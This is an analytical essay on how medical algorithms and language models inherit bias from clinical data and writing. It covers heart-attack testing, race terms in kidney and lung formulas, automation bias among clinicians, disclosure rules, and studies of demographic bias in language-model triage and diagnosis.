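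Finding patients who should have been tested was harder. A high predicted risk in an untested patient doesn't prove that the doctor made a mistake, because the doctor could see things about the patient that weren't in the model's data. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would find 2,738 more cases, about ten times as many as doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECG data for the patients who had it, predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

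They therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and later diagnoses of heart damage or blockages among untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. It was 8.3% in the two highest-risk categories combined, which contained 0.9% of the untested patients, or roughly 540 visits in the test data.

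In many of these cases, doctors seem to have missed the risk rather than decided that the patients were too frail for treatment. If they had recognized the danger, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing medication. But among the highest-risk untested patients who did not get an ECG, 4.3% had an event.

### Would more tests have helped?

High event rates show that patients were in danger, but not that a test would have saved them. To find out whether testing saved patients, the researchers compared hospital shifts. Some teams test more than others, and patients don't choose which team is on duty when they arrive, so comparing shifts at the same hour and on the same day of the week is a little like running a randomized experiment.

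On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better. But among the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the death rate over the following year was 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, or about a third lower.

This result depends on similar patients arriving on each shift, and on the shift affecting their health only through testing. Patients looked similar on recorded characteristics, with only a tiny difference in predicted risk. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a team that tests more may also be more attentive in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer answer that better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too, but attentive care may matter most for the sickest patients.

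The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In a related analysis, the highest-testing shifts tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients, while the lowest-testing shifts tested 5.8%. If the two comparisons cover similar shifts, there was about one fewer death for every ten extra tests (2.6 ÷ 26.5). That is a large reduction for a group in which about 8% died within a year. The extra tests may have gone to unusually sick patients, or the estimate may be too high.

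The researchers are also unsure how common undertesting is. Depending on their assumptions, fixing it would increase the number of tests by 15.6% to 99.5%. They found both kinds of error again in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, but those records did not show who had received an ECG, which makes it harder to rule out the explanation that doctors considered some patients too frail.

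Doctors' mistakes had a pattern. A simple model with 49 variables best fit their decisions, whereas predicting the actual results took 224 variables. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk.

The study provides less evidence about bias between groups. Doctors tested women and older patients slightly more than their predicted risk warranted, and Hispanic patients slightly less. But the model learned risk from who received a stent or bypass, which doctors decide. If cardiologists were slower to treat women, the model would underestimate women's risk, and doctors would seem to test them too often.

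A randomized trial could show whether such a model helps patients. NBER, an American economics research organization, describes plans for a trial of an AI model that guides heart attack testing in emergency departments, but no results seem to be available. *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that a trial of a different AI tool for heart attack diagnosis found no improvement in patients' outcomes. Among patients sent home, 0.86% died or had a heart attack within 30 days at hospitals with the tool, compared with 1.1% at hospitals without it.

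### When an imperfect outcome is the better label

In a 2023 talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer told his audience that "AI is just data" and asked which variable a model of heart attacks is predicting. Reported pain and later events are both flawed answers to that kind of question. Their flaws do the most damage when they are related to something the model can detect:

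E[label | inputs] = E[truth | inputs] + E[error | inputs]

Suppose a model is meant to predict how much pain comes from the knee, but is trained on the pain patients report. Poor sleep or a bad week adds only random error if it leaves no trace on the X-ray, but long-term stress that is more common among Black patients can bias the predictions if the model can recognize race. If the model is trained on radiologists' grades instead, and the grading system ignores a kind of damage, the training doesn't teach the model to detect that damage, however many X-rays are used.

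Later events are an imperfect measure of missed disease here, as they were for the ECG models. Apart from deaths, the heart study recorded an event only if the patient returned to the same health system, so it would undercount events in people who went elsewhere or could not get care. Treatment can also prevent the event, so later events are a better measure of missed disease in untested patients than in treated ones.

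Some outcomes are little better than a doctor's opinion as training labels. In the review by Gillani and colleagues, models that predicted knee replacement had the highest median AUROC, at 0.87, compared with 0.79 for models that predicted worsening symptoms. But surgery, like medical costs, depends partly on access to care, so a model could predict it well and still rate the knees of patients who can't get it as healthier than they are.

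An outcome is most useful as a label when it doesn't depend on the judgment researchers want to check. Patients can report pain that a radiologist's grade doesn't explain. The heart study took its data on deaths from Social Security records, which include patients no doctor had suspected of having a heart attack.

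## Whether inherited bias is easier to remove from a model than from a doctor

Changing a program probably takes little work, which is Mullainathan's main reason for thinking algorithms are easier to fix than people. But patients benefit only when hospitals use the corrected version, and in the cases researchers have followed, adoption took longer than changing the formula. Some hospitals took years to adopt the new versions, and they had no way to compensate some of the patients the old ones had harmed.

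### Known faults in products on sale

The algorithm that predicted medical costs is the obvious test case. In 2019 its manufacturer and the auditors showed that changing what it predicted removed most of the bias, but no independent audit of the risk scores that hospitals use today seems to have been published. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since then in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast from an American health policy research organization. An interview can't replace a new audit, which would need the current scores, the target they predict, and patients' later health records.

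Even when a vendor releases a better product, hospitals may keep the old one, as many did with the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

According to the California Health Care Foundation, harmful algorithms stay in use because responsibility for them is split. Clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and payers each control part of what happens to a tool, so it is hard for them to act together. A hospital that wants to change one doctor's habits knows which person to approach.

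### The race term in kidney formulas

The best evidence on removing bias comes from formulas far simpler than a neural network. Many of these formulas contained a race term, a number that changed the result according to the patient's recorded race. The most consequential race term was in the formulas for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter, in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail.

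The race term raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. Black Americans had higher creatinine on average, and the formula's developers conjectured that this came from greater muscle mass rather than weaker kidneys.

A 16% difference matters because of a threshold. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, American patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their kidney function falls below 20. With the race term, a Black patient reached that point only when the same formula without it would have given

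20 ÷ 1.16 = 17.2

If kidney function declines by 2 units a year, losing the extra 2.8 units takes about 17 months. A White patient with the same age, sex and creatinine would already be accumulating waiting time over those months.

In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached the eGFR threshold for transplant eligibility sooner when their eGFR was calculated without the race term. Doctors can check either estimate by measuring kidney function directly, though this takes more work. The study found that commonly used estimates matched direct measurements poorly. Removing the race term therefore ended a systematic delay, but it did not make eGFR accurate for each patient.

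### What happened after the formula changed

The official change to race-free estimates of kidney function was fast by medical standards. Two kidney organizations set up a task force in 2020, and a race-free equation followed in 2021. In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, required race-neutral estimates for everyone joining the kidney waiting list.

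That rule did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late because of the old formula. A second policy, from 2023, required transplant programs to apply for the lost waiting time on their behalf. More than 21,000 candidates regained time, typically 1.7 years, according to Boston Medical Center, whose researchers helped evaluate the policy. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings.

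This is rare evidence that correcting a biased formula changed patients' treatment as well as their scores. The gain is modest, and because the policy adds no kidneys, other candidates presumably waited longer. The study, which HealthDay (2026) describes as quasi-experimental, compared transplant rates before and after the policy, so other changes in the transplant system could explain part of the increase.

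The remedy also depended on old medical records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 Black patients who were eligible for extra waiting time at one transplant center:

| Outcome by April 2024 | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 (40%) |
| No time, because the required laboratory records were unavailable | 104 (38%) |
| Already transplanted | 26 (9%) |
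| Removed from the list | 26 (9%) |
| Died | 9 (3%) |

To get time back, a patient needed a past blood test showing that their kidney function would have been low enough under the new equation. Patients who had rarely seen a doctor before their kidneys failed were probably the least likely to have such a test. If so, the correction missed some of the people with the worst access to care, much as a label based on diagnoses does. Patients who got time back gained between one month and 21 years.

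Besides affecting waiting time, the old formulas contributed to delays in referring Black patients to kidney specialists, according to Mass General Brigham. Earlier treatment might have kept a patient's kidneys working, and no later policy can provide it retroactively.

*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that, years later, health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in medication decisions. Switching can have a quick effect. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* describes twelve health systems around Philadelphia where 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list after the systems adopted a race-free equation.

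### Lungs, hearts and childbirth

Kidney formulas were part of a wider change. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and hospitals are dropping tools that use race. But lung formulas have changed more slowly. A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out, and its software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Race-based versions set that value lower for Black patients, so the same low result looked closer to normal.

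CERCA, New York City's Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms, successfully pressed the American Thoracic Society to update its recommendations on these formulas. But in its first years, the coalition's seven participating health systems removed race adjustment from only one of three priority algorithms. As of 2024, five of the eight institutions that chose to work on lung tests were still planning the change, according to the Digital Medicine Society.

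Removing the lung term could also have mixed effects. When a result looks worse, doctors may diagnose lung disease earlier, but a surgeon may also conclude that a patient with lung cancer is too frail for an operation.

Some race terms work in the opposite direction. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* lists a heart disease calculator that gives Black patients a higher risk than other patients with equivalent risk factors. This may lead doctors to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins disproportionately to Black patients. Whether that is overtreatment or useful prevention depends on whether their risk really is higher, which the presence of a race term doesn't establish.

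The New York project also produced a nearly direct comparison between a formula and a doctor. One of its three priorities was a calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a cesarean. The institutions working on it found that their clinicians hardly used the calculator, but that race still often influenced how they counseled patients and managed labor. Removing race from the calculator would therefore have changed very little. The project responded by encouraging clinicians to make these decisions together with patients, which is harder to carry out and to check than a new equation.

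### When a race term corrects for poor records

Two of the researchers who exposed racial bias in medicine also support keeping race as an input in some models. Obermeyer led the audit of the cost algorithm, and Pierson led the study of knee pain. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue that a model may need race when its other inputs are less reliable for one group.

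A family history of colorectal cancer, for example, normally marks a person as higher risk. If doctors ask Black patients about it less often, or if Black patients know less about their relatives' illnesses, then "no family history" in the record is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a White one, but a model that doesn't use race as an input has to treat the two entries alike.

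*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that the presence and completeness of a family history differed significantly by sex, race, ethnicity and language.

Zink and her co-authors used a study of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants had slightly more colorectal cancer over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%), and more answered that they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). The researchers trained one model without race. They trained another that added race in two places, once on its own and once in combination with family history:

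log odds of cancer = other factors + *a* × history + *b* × Black + *c* × (history × Black)

The last term lets family history count for more in one group than in the other. The table shows the resulting odds of cancer in each model, relative to those of someone with no known family history. In the model with race, that person is also White.

| Known family history | Model without race | Model with race, White | Model with race, Black |
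|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 1 | 1.38 |
| Yes | 1.26 | 1.80 | 1.40 |

A known family history raised the odds by 80% for White participants and by almost nothing for Black participants. The model without race applied a single intermediate effect that fitted neither group. It also underestimated risk overall for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration for both groups.

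AUROC barely changed, from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants. The effect on screening priority was larger. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the model without race, and 74.4% under the model with it. In this case, removing race would have directed screening away from Black patients.

The researchers conclude that underreported family history is an important cause of these results. That seems too strong, because missing histories alone would have a small effect. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, as in the White group, and everyone who reported one was right. Then only 2.7% of the Black participants with no reported history would actually have one. If a real history multiplies risk by 1.74, as the researchers estimated for White participants, these unreported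 histories would raise the group's average risk by 2% (0.027 × 0.74). A reported history would still multiply a Black participant's risk by about 1.7. Even if 20% of Black participants had a real history, the multiplier would be about 1.6, well above the researchers' estimate of 0.98.

Mistaken reports, such as naming the wrong kind of cancer, would weaken the link much more than missing reports would. Chance may also play a part, since the estimate for Black participants has a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.29. Family history remained more predictive for White participants when the researchers coded the answers in other ways. The researchers say that Black participants' higher risk probably has several causes, including unequal access to screening.

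The race term improved predictions in these data, whatever the cause, which is a sound practical reason to use it. But no one can tell when the term will stop being accurate without knowing what it corrects for. A hospital that began recording family histories properly for everyone, for example, would need to re-estimate it.

Zink and her co-authors warn that a race term may not help when a model learns from a biased label. In the invented example with two equally ill groups, the model could reproduce the doctors' missed diagnoses only because it knew each patient's group. Including race can therefore correct for bad records of risk factors but make bad records of disease more harmful. A developer has to find out which records are worse before deciding whether to include it.

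Including race in a model raises concerns besides accuracy. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the objections that such a model judges individuals partly by the averages of their group, and that doctors may come to see race as a biological cause of illness rather than a social category. It also describes the opposite concern, that leaving race out could make predictions less accurate for everyone and especially disadvantage minority patients. Runquist gives hospitals criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model, which seems more sensible than a single rule for every tool.

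### Whether doctors notice a biased model

A hospital might still use a biased model safely if its doctors recognized the model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause. They assessed the first two patients alone and the next six with a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. For the ninth, they received advice from an imaginary colleague.

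One of the biased models, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that these maps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

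| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had designed the explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model. The explanations recovered only about 2 points of the lost accuracy, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study also can't rule out that explanations recover more than half of the loss.

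When clinicians saw predictions without explanations, the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. If a hospital's model behaved like the biased one for some patients and like the standard one for the rest, clinicians' average accuracy would fall once the biased predictions reached more than about a fifth of patients, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. If the affected group were smaller, those patients would be worse off while the hospital's average improved, and most hospitals would look at the average.

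Most of the loss came from clinicians accepting diseases that patients did not have. Labels that omit missed diagnoses would instead push a model toward missing disease. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says a model trained on data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women could learn that being female means lower risk. The study provides less evidence on whether clinicians would catch that kind of error. It was also a web survey, so clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test.

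In the team's next trial, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for the same kind of patient. On decisions where the model was mostly wrong, 62% of their choices were correct without its help and 50% with it. With it, they did leave more illnesses untreated, and they also gave more unnecessary treatments. The model's errors were ordinary ones, not concentrated in one group.

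The trial also tested a possible safeguard, in which the program hid its doubtful predictions from some clinicians and showed a message deferring to them instead. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then undertreated patients more often than when they had worked without AI. This increase was largest among those who had not used AI in their practice before. Clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had all confirmed that it did not mean this.

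The safeguard also relied on known diagnoses, which a hospital would not have when using the model. The researchers used them to decide which predictions to hide, so every wrong prediction was hidden, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real program would have to estimate which predictions were wrong. If it based those estimates on biased labels, it would rate the errors it had learned from them as reliable.

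Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These figures probably overstate the effect, because doctors might stop trusting a product that made so many errors in daily use.

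Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared two groups who could choose whether to consult a language model's advice, which was all correct for one group and partly erroneous for the other. Patel, who writes a newsletter on health care technology, gives what appear to be the study's results. The group with only correct advice scored 84.9%, and the other group scored 14 points lower. Since both groups had AI advice, the difference measures the harm of the errors, though Patel attributes it to using AI.

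Warnings may work better than explanations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much of the bias they acquired. The samples and diseases were fictitious to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. Doctors can check a model's advice against their own knowledge, but they have less time than the participants did and many more warnings to read.

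These experiments are a good reason not to leave a known bias in a model and count on doctors to compensate. They also weaken the contrast between fixing models and fixing people, because a biased model that advises a doctor makes the doctor's decisions more biased, and the hospital then has to correct both the model and the doctor.

### What disclosure rules require

Kleinberg and colleagues made their optimism conditional on access to an algorithm's data and design, and documentation rules provide some of that access. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates high-risk systems including many medical devices, has the broadest requirements. Developers must record where their data came from, how they labeled it, and what they assume it measures. The last requirement could expose a poor proxy, because a developer who uses cost to represent illness would have to state that assumption. This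 information goes mainly to regulators and the bodies that certify products, not to the public.

The Act also requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but how they should do this is "completely undefined," according to Ceccon and colleagues. They add that legislation and standards treat adequate representation of each group in the data as central. In their experiments, wrong labels could do more damage than missing patients, so a developer could try to meet the rules and still overlook the larger problem.

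In the United States, a 2024 federal rule required developers of certified medical records software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including what each tool outputs, whose data it was trained on, whether race is an input, and how the developer checked for fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these disclosures. Hospitals can also ask vendors for the information, and Runquist supplies sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it. A large hospital system may be able to get a vendor to sign such clauses, but a small one has less bargaining power. Neither the federal disclosures nor these contracts help outside researchers.

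Voluntary standards call for more detail. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group published in December 2024, people who compile health datasets should document where the data came from, which groups are missing and any known biases, and developers should report how their models perform in different groups.

Even complete documentation would not include all the evidence that the auditors of the cost algorithm had. A statement that "the model predicts next year's costs" could have raised the suspicion of bias, but the auditors needed individual patients' scores linked to later diagnoses and blood tests to show that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

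### Tools that look for bias in data

Software can do some of the searching for bias. *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tool for examining training data. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile," a set of measurements that would accompany a dataset. For instance, they train a classifier to predict sex or race from the other inputs and report its AUROC, which measures how easily a model could tell two groups apart.

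Because the measures work without any outside information, the profile is easy to produce, but a clean result can't rule out missed diagnoses. An auditor can use the profile to decide where to look, though somebody still has to reexamine some of the patients.

Records of a model's behavior after a hospital installs it can expose faults that testing missed. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a system for keeping such records, and its use with a hospital model called BEACON. The logs showed that BEACON partly used recent laboratory tests as a proxy for clinicians' concern, so a patient's risk score fell when nobody had ordered a test for a while. A doctor could mistake a drop caused by old data for a real drop in the patient's risk.

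BEACON's developers anticipated this problem and tested for it before the model went into use, but found only a minor effect. Their test excluded the moments when key measurements were missing, which is when the fault appears. Nobody can search a doctor's past reasoning in this way, which gives models an advantage if hospitals keep the logs and let someone read them.

The model also appears to have been changing the data. In the logs, clinicians ordered tests in 74% of the four-hour periods after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. Some of that difference must be because the patients were sicker, but clinicians were probably also ordering tests to check the alarms. If so, sick patients whom the model misses will get fewer tests, and the hospital records used to train a later version will contain less evidence that they were ill.

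## Whether medical language models inherit the same biases

When an X-ray model misses disease in one group of patients, researchers can look for the cause in its target, its labels or the instrument that supplied its data. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need to be examined separately because no single clinical label defines what they learn. They first learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, including "extensive portions of the internet", a researcher told TechTarget. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers, and bias could enter at either stage.

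Language models probably get some of their bias from medical writing. *Same child, different risk*, a 2026 paper on childhood obesity, cites Omiye and colleagues (2023), who found that four major commercial models repeated debunked claims about race in medicine. Doctors had published and taught such claims for decades, so the models could easily have learned them from text.

### Changing only the patient's description

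Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the words that describe the patient's group. "A 47-year-old male" becomes "a 47-year-old Black male", for instance, and everything else stays the same. They then calculate

effect of the description = average answer for one version − average answer for the other

Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment worked the same way, but a model can answer millions of questions without anyone faxing anything.

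A single changed answer means little, because many language models can give different answers to an identical question. But if the description had no effect, the answers would change in each direction about equally often. If changes in one direction are consistently more common, the description must be the cause, since nothing else differs.

The test doesn't show which answer is right, and some differences may be reasonable. For example, a patient with no home may need a hospital bed because they have nowhere to recover. The test also changes only one word, whereas a real patient's race or income may show in their address, their insurance or the way a nurse wrote the notes. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines indirect cues like these. Swapping a word in a complete case description also can't reveal whether real descriptions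 leave out symptoms because clinicians ask one group fewer questions.

### The 2025 study in Nature Medicine

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published what was then the largest test of this kind. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic. They presented each case with 31 different patient identities and once with none. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

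The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients. The largest differences involved mental health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports a six- to sevenfold excess of mental health referrals for LGBTQIA+ subgroups.

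An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 synthetic cases and ran the commercial model in September 2024. The differences varied by question. All nine models showed significant differences in mental health recommendations, seven in where to treat the patient, four in testing and only two in urgency. Across all the models, patients described as Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender had urgency scores 0.015 to 0.018 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 15 to 18 extra "urgent" ratings per 1,000 patients.

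Later studies suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the task. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found mental health referrals less likely for some Black subgroups. In a study of acute pain that Patel summarizes, ten models recommended more or stronger opioids for Black patients but also rated them at high risk of addiction. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that one, Qwen, rated the need for pain medication lower for women.

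These results make it hard to say that language models are generally biased for or against a group. A hospital would have to test each model on the specific decision it planned to use that model for.

### Teams of models

Some developers now have several copies of a language model discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that the copies will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this discussion also removes racial bias.

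The researchers tested teams of language models on 120 real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Each team had five copies of one model, which rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The copies first answered separately, then read some of the other copies' answers and revised their own over two rounds. A final step used the results to make the decision. The researchers tried five models and four arrangements for which copies could read each other's answers, making 20 kinds of team, and ran each kind three times.

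In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the Black versions of the patients as more urgent, on average, than the White versions, and the other three runs were tied. The runs are not independent, because they all used the same 120 cases, but the agreement across five models is still striking. In their final decisions, the teams also usually rated Hispanic and Asian versions as more urgent than White ones. Changing the patient's sex made no difference to the final decisions of the one model tested for this.

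The differences were small, averaging 0.02 to 0.07 of an urgency level. In one typical team, the two versions got the same rating in 331 of 360 comparisons. The Black version was rated more urgent in 23 and the White version in 6.

Pooling the copies' answers, like averaging doctors' opinions, reduces scatter but not an error they all share. Discussion can enlarge that error. In one case, a man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies rated the White version of the case at level 3. Three rated the Black version at level 2 and two at level 3, but those two switched after reading the others' answers, so the team ended up unanimous on both versions, with ratings one level apart.

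A simple majority vote among copies of a model widens the gap in borderline cases and narrows it in clearer ones. Suppose each of five independent copies has a 60% chance of choosing level 2 for the Black version and a 40% chance for the White version. The majority would choose level 2 for 68% of Black patients and 32% of White patients, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 36. If the chances were 20% and 10%, the majority would choose it for 6% and 1%, halving the gap. The real teams exchanged answers instead of simply voting, but their effect on the gap also varied. It grew in 12 of the 20 kinds of team, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one.

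Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the gap:

| Change to the team | Effect on the racial gap |
|---|---|
| Tell the final step to ignore race | Changed by no more than about 0.02, in no consistent direction |
| Hide race from the final step | About the same as telling it to ignore race |
| Tell every copy, and the final step, to guard against bias | Grew in 17 of 20 kinds of team |
| Hide race from every copy | Zero, because the two versions become identical |

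Hiding race from the final step came too late, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Instructions were also less effective than in Omar's published study, where a prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so both findings can be right.

The method in the last row didn't make the teams noticeably less accurate, but it worked perfectly only because the two versions differed by a single word. With a real record, a model could still respond to indirect cues about race. Wang and colleagues propose showing each copy a different racial version of the same patient, so that the copies' disagreements cancel out. When every copy could read all the others, this cut the gap between copies shown the Black version and copies shown the White version by at least 67%. When each copy could read only the one before it, the gap grew in three of the five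 models.

A doctor reading the models' explanations would probably not have noticed the problem. In an additional experiment, two of the models gave reasons for their ratings. The final ratings differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race.

The study is from October 2026, but its models date from 2024 and 2025 and are small enough for researchers to run on their own computers. The strongest current models might do better or worse.

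### A bias in the opposite direction

Copying doctors' past decisions is at most part of the reason the models tilt toward urgency for Black patients, because we would expect copying alone to make them give Black patients less care. The cost audit found lower spending on equally ill Black patients, and Chang found less testing of Black patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of Wang and colleagues' cases.

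The models may have learned from writing about inequality. Medical literature often reports that Black patients have worse outcomes, so a model might treat the word "Black" as a sign of higher risk. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, predicted death rates of 56.5% for White patients and up to 62.3% for Black patients. A model that learned this way would still inherit bias from human sources, but not doctors' tendency to undertreat. Another possibility is that the people who rated answers during training preferred ones that took minority patients' symptoms more seriously. These studies don't test either explanation, and both could be partly right.

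Not every difference runs against the older pattern. Recommending more scans for richer patients resembles the familiar inequality in access to care.

Wang and colleagues think it is harmful to rate Black patients as slightly more urgent, because emergency departments have limited staff and moving one patient forward delays another. Their accuracy results complicate this a little. For the 60 cases with a recorded urgency level, the models underestimated urgency more often than they overestimated it, relative to the hospital's rating. Extra urgency could therefore bring a rating closer to the hospital's, and four of the five models made slightly smaller errors when the patient was described as Black. But hospital staff assigned the recorded levels, so those may also be biased.

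Even so, this tilt is a poor remedy for past undertreatment. It depends on how somebody described the patient, regardless of whether a doctor had overlooked their illness. A Black patient whose record doesn't mention race may get no benefit from it. The dizziness study also shows that asking a different question can reverse the tilt.

### Doctors with a language model's advice

Clinicians often follow the advice of a deliberately biased image model, so a language model's advice could also affect how fairly they treat patients. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this with 50 American physicians in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*.

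Each physician watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. Half, chosen at random, saw a white man, and the other half saw a Black woman following the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, then could change their answers after getting advice from GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023. For the first two questions, the researchers supplied a prepared response. For the other two, the physicians could ask the chatbot whatever they liked.

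| Correct answers | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

After the advice, the physicians' accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points for both patients, and the gap between the two barely changed, from 16 points to 15.

The gap also favored the Black woman, the opposite of what researchers had found in an earlier study with the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching. The trial can't show what happens when doctors start out biased against Black patients. Centola says in Reissman's *Generative AI Can Help Doctors Diagnose Patients* that "we don't know" how greater initial bias would have affected the results.

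The equal improvement is also less surprising given the advice the physicians received. GPT-4's suggestions stayed much the same when the researchers varied the patient's race and sex in their prompts, and the researchers gave every physician consistent advice on the first two questions. If doctors tend to accept advice that is the same for both patients, their answers for both should improve. A model that gives different advice for different patients, as in the studies by Omar and Wang, is more worrying.

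The trial had only 25 physicians per patient and one medical case. Every physician received AI advice, so some of the improvement could have come from having a second chance to answer. ChatGPT's advice also changed after the trial. By May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days for this patient instead of correctly sending them to the emergency department.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

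Language models have become much better at diagnosis since that trial. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

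*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version works. One language model plays five roles, which include ranking the possible diagnoses, picking tests and looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient. It then asks questions and orders tests, and a second program reveals the results from the full case.

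The comparison is a bit unfair to the physicians, because in real hospitals general physicians would refer many of these patients to specialists. Still, the gap is so large that the system's diagnostic ability is hard to dismiss.

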